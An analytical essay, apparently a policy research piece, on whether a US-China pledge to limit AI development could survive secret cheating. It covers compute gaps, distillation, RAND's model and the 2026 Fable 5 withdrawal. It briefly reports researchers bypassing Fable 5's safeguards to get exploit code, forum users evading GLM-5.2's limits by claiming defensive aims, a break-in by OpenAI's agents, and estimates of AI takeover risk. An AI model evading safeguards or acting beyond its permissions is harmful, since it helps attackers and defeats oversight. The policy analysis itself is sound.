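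A follower that learns a method still needs the chips to use it. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. American companies are building data centres that will each hold millions of AI chips, while export controls and a less advanced domestic chip industry hold Chinese developers back.

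The spending figures compare companies, not the two countries' total compute. If the Chinese government discovered American cheating, it could pool several companies' chips in one national project, which would narrow the gap.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute might catch up. Each works only if it helps the developer with less compute much more than it helps the rival, because equal gains would leave the tenfold gap unchanged.

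A poorer developer may struggle to discover better algorithms faster than the leader. Scarcity does encourage efficiency, but testing ideas at scale takes compute, and richer laboratories can pay the best researchers more. Copying the leader's innovations also takes time. Even if the poorer developer understood them perfectly on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved on. American laboratories also learn from Chinese papers and open models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the work of research.

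The third way is distillation, which Epoch AI finds the most promising. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. But a follower can't distil a model it can't access, so a secret project would leave it with only the two less helpful ways to compensate for a shortage of chips.

Chinese developers can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad through cloud services, or wait for domestic production to improve. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but was much less certain about the longer run.

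### When the secret model speeds up research

A leader can also use its best model to do AI research. A follower that later copies the model gets its capabilities, but not the months of faster research the leader has already had. Epoch AI therefore warns that the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in compute stays the same.

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. But Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, because promising ideas still need compute to test them at scale. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress in this way would require staff to be about forty times as productive.

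If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that using the model sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. After a secret year, a cheater with that speedup would be nearly 16 months of ordinary progress ahead, instead of 12. Once the complier found out and resumed work at the ordinary pace, it would fall behind by another 0.3 months every month. The assumption in the previous section's worked example was that the complier steadily closes the gap after discovery. Here it would need to copy the cheater or get similar help from its own AI just to stop the gap from growing.

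The 1.3 figure is rough. It probably overstates the cheater's relative advantage at that time, because Anthropic's staff compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, whereas a complier would still have its permitted models. But the survey dates from the spring, and a later secret model could help much more.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a mathematical model of when a lead fades and when it reinforces itself. The model tracks three gaps between two economies: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The leader starts with an advantage in all three that lasts between 3 and 24 months. After that, whether the lead fades or grows depends on how the gaps affect one another.

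If there is enough hardware and investment adjusts quickly, two equations are enough to show whether the lead lasts. With x as the gap in quality and z as the gap in use:

change in x per year = a × x + b × z

change in z per year = c × x + d × z

The number *a* is negative if knowledge spreads to the follower faster than the leader's AI helps the leader pull ahead. At −0.14, the quality gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If *a* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI, so the gap reinforces itself. The number *b* measures how much wide use improves the technology, for instance by generating data, and *c* measures how much improvements in the technology widen its use. The number *d* is always negative in the model, because followers gradually adopt AI too.

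When *a* and *d* are both negative, the gaps close only if *a* × *d* is larger than *b* × *c*. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, which makes *a* × *d* 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *b* × *c* is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, *b* × *c* is 0.81 and the lead grows even though knowledge is spreading. A positive *a* makes the lead grow whatever the other values are. Another equation adds a loop through hardware, in which a richer leader builds more data centres, uses more AI and becomes richer still.

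Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was about 30 per cent richer on average after 20 years.

The length of the initial head start hardly affected whether the gaps closed. With fast investment, they closed in about 20 per cent of runs after a three-month head start and in 22 per cent after a two-year one. The longer head start did make a hundredfold gap more common, raising its share of runs from 46 to 62 per cent. For a pledge, this means that even two years of successful cheating would eventually lose their value if knowledge spreads faster than the lead compounds, as those who think a cheater gains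 little assume. Otherwise, three months could be enough to start a lasting advantage.

But the result that gaps usually grow depends heavily on the chosen values. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so in five-eighths of the runs the leader's AI reinforced its own progress by assumption. Those runs made up 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The share of runs with each outcome therefore doesn't show how likely that outcome is in reality.

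The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a calculation that bears directly on secrecy. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress affects the overall quality of AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage after others have imitated the rest:

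0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

A secret project would probably keep more than a quarter. If it kept half, the result would be about 1, twice the highest value in the simulations. But secrecy would also weaken the other loops, because a cheater can't sell a hidden model or use it across the whole economy. It would learn less from use and earn less to spend on hardware, so its advantage would depend mainly on AI that speeds up AI research.

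Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response was to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases in which AI did not reinforce its own progress, but only 12 per cent of those in which it did. Acting earlier worked better, but that is difficult for a follower that doesn't know it is being overtaken. The model measures income, which isn't the same as military power, and leaves out allies and other countries.

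### If the United States is the cheater

China would be in a difficult position if it kept the pledge while the United States secretly broke it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its Claude models and training their own models on the results. If those accusations are right, American products have been an important source of training data for Chinese developers. A secret American project would give them no such data. They could keep learning from the permitted models, but once the breach was discovered they would have to find the newer methods themselves, with less compute and after a period of holding back to comply with the pledge.

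JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that China controls critical parts of the hardware supply chain, so it could try to slow the American project as well as catch up with it. The bank, a Mythos launch partner, warned in May that models like Mythos could "widen capability asymmetries overnight", but it also expected China to develop comparable technology. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well have very good systems they keep private, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

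### Whether the secret would last

Defenders of the more optimistic view can answer that a project of this size is hard to hide. Mythos offers some support for this. According to *Claude Mythos* (alexcloudstar, 2026), an accidental data leak exposed the model nine days before its announcement. The leak came about a month after Anthropic's staff began using the model. A government could guard its project more closely than a company preparing a launch with dozens of partners, but it would also need to keep the secret for much longer.

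Foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for a secret AI project, though they can misjudge even public progress. Axios reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American models faster than the agencies had expected.

Another answer is that a model brings no advantage until someone uses it, and that using it reveals it. This is most convincing for cyberattacks. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, and a state that exploited many such flaws at once would make its victims suspicious. It could instead exploit a few at a time and let the victims blame skilled human hackers. Research, the use that could extend the lead furthest, is even easier to conceal, because a model can design experiments for its own successor without accessing a foreign network.

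Discovery would not end the lead immediately either. Chinese developers knew about Mythos Preview from April 7 and were free to train whatever they liked. In July, more than three months later, the strongest open-weight model still fell short of Mythos Preview in AISI's and CAISI's tests. A state that had kept the pledge would learn less from discovering a secret project than these developers learned from Anthropic's announcement, and it would first have to restart the work it had given up.

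## The view that restraint is pointless when capabilities spread anyway

Released models spread much faster than a secret project would, and critics of AI restraint conclude that a state gains nothing by holding back. They argue that a rival, or a country outside the deal, catches up anyway, so a state that complies gives up its lead for nothing. They also argue that a dangerous ability soon appears in models anyone can download, so two governments can't keep it from criminals and terrorists even if both honour the pledge.

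### A lead given up for nothing

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) responds to Amodei's call to pace AI development. Leavy argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Amodei's plan would endanger both, in Leavy's view, and slowing down now would be "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models, since users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

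David Sacks, an AI investor who has advised Trump on technology, said in June that the United States led by only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he warned that America might lose the race and called for light regulation (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). Days later, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". The British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a much wider gap in cyber skills.

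Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, expects that attempts to keep China from getting advanced AI will fail: "Beijing will get there sooner or later, probably within a handful of years."

Other countries could also supply alternatives when one state restricts its models. Lawfare reports that after the United States restricted two American models in June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model within two days, and a Japanese laboratory joined in.

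### A dangerous ability in everyone's hands

In a June newsletter titled "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot", Uren (2026) argued that freely available models had caught up with Anthropic's best hacking model, so it no longer mattered much who could use it. Uren wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle" and attributed this belief to the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warns of a transformation in cyber risk: "The timeline is not years, it is months." But it doesn't mention open-weight models or call control impossible.

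A company that sells access to a model can watch for attacks, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the founder of a security company said an attacker can run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 privately and "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how to get around the model's restrictions, which sometimes required only claiming that they wanted to protect their own company.

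However, having the weights doesn't make someone a capable attacker. A security consultant told Axios that much AI-written malware was still poor and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. GLM-5.2 also needs far more computing power than a desktop computer has.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Both arguments drew on an episode in June 2026 involving Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying Anthropic model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and said it sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein experts. Fable 5 had the same skills, but its safeguards passed sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was very strong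 at ordinary programming. The payments company Stripe reported that it had made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months.

On the evening of June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model itself. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

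Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers the next day and published the weights on June 16, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Within about a week, Z.ai's market value had passed HK$1 trillion, or about US$128 billion. The order didn't affect Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which did better than GLM-5.2 in most of the US government's later tests. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* therefore exaggerates in saying that, for many people outside the United States, the best model they could legally use was now a free Chinese download.

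More than 40 security experts signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. Alex Stamos, who led the group, called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down American capabilities while China was stockpiling software flaws (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Sacks warned that restricting the best American models would undercut Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation objected in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the government was in effect licensing models when no one, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to qualify.

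Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. Every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it had an interest in this result. If the result is right, the order restricted a capability that was already widely available.

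The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the government more early access to new models. So Lutnick's explanation doesn't support the idea that GLM-5.2 had made the controls pointless. The withdrawal didn't prompt Z.ai to build the Chinese model, which it must have trained before June 12.

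### Did GLM-5.2 match the withdrawn models?

GLM-5.2 matched earlier American models, not the two that Anthropic withdrew. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as on a par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. CAISI and AISI both found that its cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6. CAISI didn't test the two withdrawn models but did test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as about as capable as Mythos 5 or slightly less so. CAISI turned off the American companies' outer layer of safeguards to measure what the models could do.

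| CAISI test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
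| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score almost the same in science and mathematics because these tests have become too easy to separate them. The choice of test helps explain why R Street Institute's *Model Panic* put GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models. Z.ai rated its own model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

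Direct comparisons between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 are mixed. GLM-5.2 ranked slightly higher for coding designs, based on human preference. It also scored 34.3 per cent on a test of fine-tuning other AI models, against 30.7 per cent for Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Fable 5 was ahead in producing business documents, with a rating of 1,587 against 1,266. If these ratings work like chess ratings, GLM-5.2 would win about one comparison in seven.

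The claim that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos centred on one narrow test, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The security company Semgrep had tested how well AI tools find a single type of flaw, which lets users open someone else's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 per cent, compared with 32 to 37 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fortune (2026) pointed out that several public models could find many of the same flaws as Mythos. Unlike those models, Mythos could also combine flaws into a working attack and carry it out, and nothing indicated that GLM-5.2 could.

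Even so, a criminal would have found GLM-5.2 more useful than Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking when the safeguards were on and nobody tried to evade them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. This supports the second argument better than any claim that the two models were equal.

Chinese developers soon came closer. On August 14, about two months after Fable 5's release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Z.ai's results list Fable 5 "w/ fallback" (*GLM-5.3*), so Opus 4.8 may have answered some questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how GLM-5.3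 measures up to an unrestricted Mythos 5.

Z.ai also says GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. If that held on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, the new model would score above 42, higher than GPT-5.5. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them.

### When the rival has promised restraint too

Leavy and Sacks object to the United States slowing down by itself or burdening its companies with rules. If the United States stopped alone, it would hold back the frontier only until China caught up, and China could then move ahead. A pledge between the two states would require China to stop as well.

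Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and in January the two states agree that for two years neither will build anything better than the best American model. China reaches that level in July and stops there. The United States has lost its lead, but neither state has the models that two more years of racing would have produced. Whether the agreement is worth losing the lead depends on how dangerous those models would have been and on whether China actually stops in July.

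Rostoum thinks China will reach advanced AI whatever the United States does, so he wants rules that apply to both. The CEPA article recommends verification, testing standards, crisis hotlines and agreed red lines for catastrophic capabilities. If the article is right that denying China the technology only delays China by a few years, a mutual limit looks more useful, because it doesn't depend on keeping China behind.

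The argument is harder to answer for third countries, since a pledge between two states doesn't bind them. But the examples from June don't show that a third country could pass the limit if the United States and China both stopped. Rio de Janeiro built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory, Sakana AI, was relying on other developers' public models. Whether followers need a leader is disputed, though. A country with its own frontier laboratory and enough chips would be a more serious problem, and the two states would have to bring it into the agreement or restrict its supply of chips.

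### What defenders can do with a few months

The second argument treats a capability that spreads after six months as if it had spread at once. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills and describes it as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. These defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

Suppose a new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months. After four months, 250 are still open, and after seven months, about 90. The three extra months would remove almost two-thirds of the flaws attackers could still use.

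The real rate varies widely between systems. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online and deal with software that its makers no longer support. They consider slow patching especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles, where a few months may not be enough. Each new model may also find flaws that the last one missed.

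Defenders benefit from the delay only if they can use the better model while attackers can't. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April gave them this advantage. The June order removed it for two weeks by taking Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were meant to be fixing flaws with it. Open models can also help defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading American models had stopped those models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, which runs much of the internet.

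In biology, a delay can give time to set up protections that keep working after the delay ends. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. These checks would still work after a model had spread, because an attacker with good instructions also needs the DNA. But screening everywhere would probably take longer than a few months to set up, and it would have to catch sequences altered to avoid detection.

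The need for restraint is growing. In an Anthropic test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised AI models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for this. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

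### An ability that nobody has built

A capability can't spread until someone has built it. In AISI's cyber tests, the most capable models have always been closed, and open-weight models have matched them later. If the United States and China both kept a pledge not to train beyond some level, it would bind their open-weight developers too. The spread of capabilities is therefore a much stronger argument against restricting access to an existing model, as the June order did, than against promising not to build the next one.

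GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are already public and will remain available whatever the two governments agree. Users may also get more out of a model without further training. The security company Aisle said in June that its AI agents were already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. Negotiators would therefore have to set the limit some way below the level of capability they fear.

They would also have to choose carefully what to limit. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, yet it is much better at hacking. Z.ai writes that this skill grew faster than expected as the company expanded the later stages of training. A pledge that restricted only model size would have missed this improvement.

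### How spread affects each kind of pledge

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is a problem for testing pledges because testing those safeguards reveals little about what people will be able to do with the model. Testing what the model can do without them is still useful, because the developer can delay or cancel the release. Amodei has suggested testing all powerful models for safety, whether or not they are open, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

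| Kind of pledge | How far spread undermines it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability or training | Completely for abilities already in open-weight models; much less for those nobody has built | Governments can't recall published weights, but if both states stop, their developers have nothing more advanced to release. Third countries remain a risk. |
| Testing and security | Partly | Users can remove safeguards that passed a test, and protecting a model from theft achieves little once an equally good one is free. Tests can still give warning before a release. |
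| Limits on use | Hardly at all between the two states | Each government can control its own forces whatever models exist. The promise doesn't bind criminals, terrorists or other countries. |

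## The view that followers slow down when the leader does

American officials and companies often accuse Chinese developers of keeping up by copying American models. Many Americans also warn that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. *America First*, an essay written shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, points out that these two claims seem to conflict. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing the American models might slow AI everywhere, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation.

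If followers learn from the leader, a leader that keeps a pledge also slows a rival that secretly breaks it, because the leader stops producing new models and methods for the rival to learn from. China would then not continue at its old pace while the United States held back, as Leavy and Sacks worry it would.

A leader's slowdown limits what a cheater gains mainly when the United States complies and China cheats. If the United States cheated, China's restraint would slow it much less, because American laboratories reach new capability levels first. They learn from Chinese papers and open models but can continue without them.

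### Homegrown and US-derived capabilities

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own computing power, researchers and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, and the use of American models to do the work of AI development. A training environment is a set of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results, so that a model can improve by trial and error.

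Proponents of this view ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if the United States slowed down, rather than how many months behind Chinese models are now. Two followers could both be six months behind, one doing all its own research and the other only copying. If the leader stopped, the first would catch up after six months and keep going, while the second would get no further than the leader's last model. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the lag alone.

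Not everything US-derived would dry up during an American pause, however.

| US-derived source | What happens if American companies stop improving their models |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | They keep arriving unless the United States enforces its export controls better. |
| Distillation | It continues, but there are no stronger American models to learn from. |
| Purchased training environments | Sales continue unless the sellers stop or the law forbids them. |
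| Espionage and returning researchers | Existing secrets can still leak, but laboratories produce fewer new ones. |
| Help from American models | It continues, but the models don't get any better. |

A pause therefore works best with stricter enforcement. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect is plausibly large and the United States could do something about it.

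Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories have built models close to America's only because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which predates GPT-6, says China is deliberately following fast. It says China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, and hopes that smuggled chips and stolen advances will keep its models one to two years behind until then, instead of four or five. If so, those chips and advances shorten China's lag by about three years. More recent estimates put the actual gap at well under a year, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that it may reach nine months at most under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

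### How fast China would catch up

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the raw American lead over China was about 4 to 8 months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States paused.

A 4-month lead means that China now has what the United States had four months ago. At the leader's former speed, China would close that gap in 4 months. If it takes 12, it is moving at only a third of that speed:

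China's speed = size of the lead ÷ time to catch up

4 ÷ 12 = 1/3, and 8 ÷ 12 = 2/3

The estimate implies that China would progress at a third to two-thirds of the leader's former speed. If China has been keeping pace until now, an American halt would slow it by at least a third. These are averages over the year. China would probably move faster at first, while it still had much to learn from existing American models, and slow down as it approached the level where the United States had stopped.

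Both figures are judgements, because no leading AI country has ever halted and nobody has seen how a follower would respond. Estimates of the lead also vary. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). If closing that lead also took a year, China's speed would be between half and three-quarters of the leader's.

A separate estimate based on computing power gives a similar result. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Doubling compute doesn't double the speed of research, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The Chinese laboratory would then progress at about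 53 per cent of the American speed (1 ÷ 1.9). This estimate is also rough, but it doesn't rely on a guess about how much China copies.

Suppose the United States leads China by six months and then stops for two years while China secretly continues. If both had kept racing, the frontier would have advanced by 24 months of ordinary progress. If China didn't need American help, it would draw level after six months and then advance the frontier by 18 months, so the American pause would have delayed the frontier by six months. If the pause slowed China to half speed, China would need a year to draw level and would advance the frontier by only six months in the second year, a delay of 18 months. Even then, the United States would end up six months behind.

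### How long the United States could hold back alone

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, or Chinese projects could pull ahead. A six-month lead would then allow the United States six months of unilateral delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the same lead would allow about a year, because China would slow down too.

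A short slowdown looks safe on either view. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the United States could hold back for a month without risking its lead, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate. A reply to the post notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on October 23, exactly six months after an American model first exceeded its ECI score.

The United States might lose little progress by slowing down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace could produce as much progress as a sprint if it prevents such setbacks. A leading laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could also match the rival's research speed with about 29 per cent of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and paying customers.

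But the people who most want a slowdown doubt that a year is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the compute that companies use to improve capabilities at 15 per cent of their total. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want to use the year to establish a more lasting policy.

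A year could still be valuable. The AI Futures Project gives an example, with numbers it admits are uncertain, in which a full-speed transition to AI better than top human experts carries a 75 per cent risk of irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation reduces the risk to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. The remaining risk is a strong reason to seek an agreement, and the project thinks a deal with China could gain years or even decades. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

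### When the follower is the cheater

If China signed a pledge that froze each state at its current level and secretly kept training, it would spend the first year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, reaching the level at which the United States had stopped. American models already in use could help it throughout that year. To go further, it would have to make its own discoveries and run the experiments that fail along the way. More experiments require more chips, which would make the project harder to hide.

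The table assumes a six-month American lead at the start and compares the results if China progresses at half the leader's former speed or at full speed. The advantage is China's lead summed over every month until discovery, as in the earlier worked example.

| China's breach discovered after | Lead at half speed | Advantage at half speed | Lead at full speed | Advantage at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
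| 12 months | none | 0 | 6 months | 18 |
| 18 months | 3 months | 9 | 12 months | 72 |
| 24 months | 6 months | 36 | 18 months | 162 |

At half speed, inspectors have a year to find the project before China gets ahead. Even after 18 months, China's accumulated advantage is only an eighth of what it would be at full speed. An American project that cheated from the first day would be 12 months past the limit after a year, with an accumulated advantage of 72 even if China had reached the limit. The United States can therefore tolerate a longer delay in detecting cheating than China can.

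The cheater's speed also affects how quickly the other state can catch up after discovering the breach. Suppose the United States discovers the breach after 18 months, when China is three months ahead, and immediately resumes its former speed. If China continues at half speed, the gap closes in six months. If China moves as fast as the United States, the gap doesn't close unless the United States can copy the secret model or use its additional compute to go faster than before.

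The warning is less clear if the pledge sets a common limit at the current American level. China could then spend a year catching up legally, with busy data centres and a full research staff. It would break the pledge only when it trained a model above that limit, and could be ahead soon afterwards. But inspectors would know the danger was approaching as Chinese models neared the limit, and China's lead would still grow slowly.

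A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that a covert Chinese project would be worthwhile even if it never took the lead, because the deal would slow America. But China would get that benefit even if it kept the pledge. Cheating adds only the chance of a secret lead, and it risks ending American restraint. The objection gives more reason to think China might sign a pledge insincerely than to think it would gain much by breaking one.

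How much a cheating state needs a leader to learn from also depends on where the leader stops. A model that can design and run experiments can give a follower answers to imitate and also help it find methods that no American laboratory has discovered. If the United States stopped only after building such models, and China obtained or matched them, China might continue past the limit at close to full speed. The advantage of freezing the leader is greatest when the limit is set below that level of capability.

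### Whether China could continue alone

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, says that espionage and stolen weights definitely don't seem to be driving Chinese innovation now. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts don't think training on American models is the only reason for China's progress, and points to greater efficiency.

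This shows that China wouldn't stop when the United States did, but the AI Futures Project doesn't claim that it would. Its estimate of one-third to two-thirds speed already allows for a lot of homegrown research. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones, which would help replace these guesses.

Even a good measurement of how much Chinese progress comes from American models could overstate how much an American pause would slow China. Followers copy because it takes fewer resources than making discoveries themselves. If new American models stopped appearing, they could move staff and chips to their own research. A laboratory that gets half its improvement from American models today might therefore lose less than half its speed.

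Astral Codex Ten claims that most advances in methods made by the United States or China quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If both countries already know most of the useful methods, a pause leaves China with a large stock of ideas it has yet to exploit. Whether it can exploit them depends heavily on its compute. In defence of an earlier scenario, the AI Futures Project wrote that China could steal American algorithms and finished model weights and still never fully close the gap, because it would have fewer chips.

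### More compute during the pause

The pause gives China time to acquire those chips. The United States can keep building data centres too, especially if its companies still earn money from existing models. But more American chips don't advance the frontier during the pause, while every additional Chinese chip helps China reach it sooner. That is why the response window in Gan's model kept shrinking even though both states were adding compute.

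Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If that holds, a Chinese developer that doubled its compute at the start of the pause would work about 1.4 times as fast and catch up in between eight and nine months instead of 12. A gradual increase in compute would save less time in a short pause, but it would matter more the longer the United States waited.

Export controls matter more than the exact length of the lead. Astral Codex Ten, citing an IFP calculation, warns that allowing exports of advanced chips to China would cut the American compute advantage from 10 to 30 times to about two times. A pause based on today's compute gap would then be much riskier. Parrack also raises the possibility that China would pool its compute while the United States couldn't, leaving a single American laboratory to compete with a national project.

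### Resuming too late

The AI Futures Project's case for the United States pausing alone depends on it speeding up again if China is about to take the lead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because it lets governments speed up or slow down according to how well they can handle the risks.

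Suppose the United States pauses with a six-month lead and expects China to progress at half speed. The United States plans to resume after nine months and needs another three to get back to full speed, so it expects the two states to be level after a year. If China is actually moving at full speed, it catches up after six months and is six months ahead by the end of the year.

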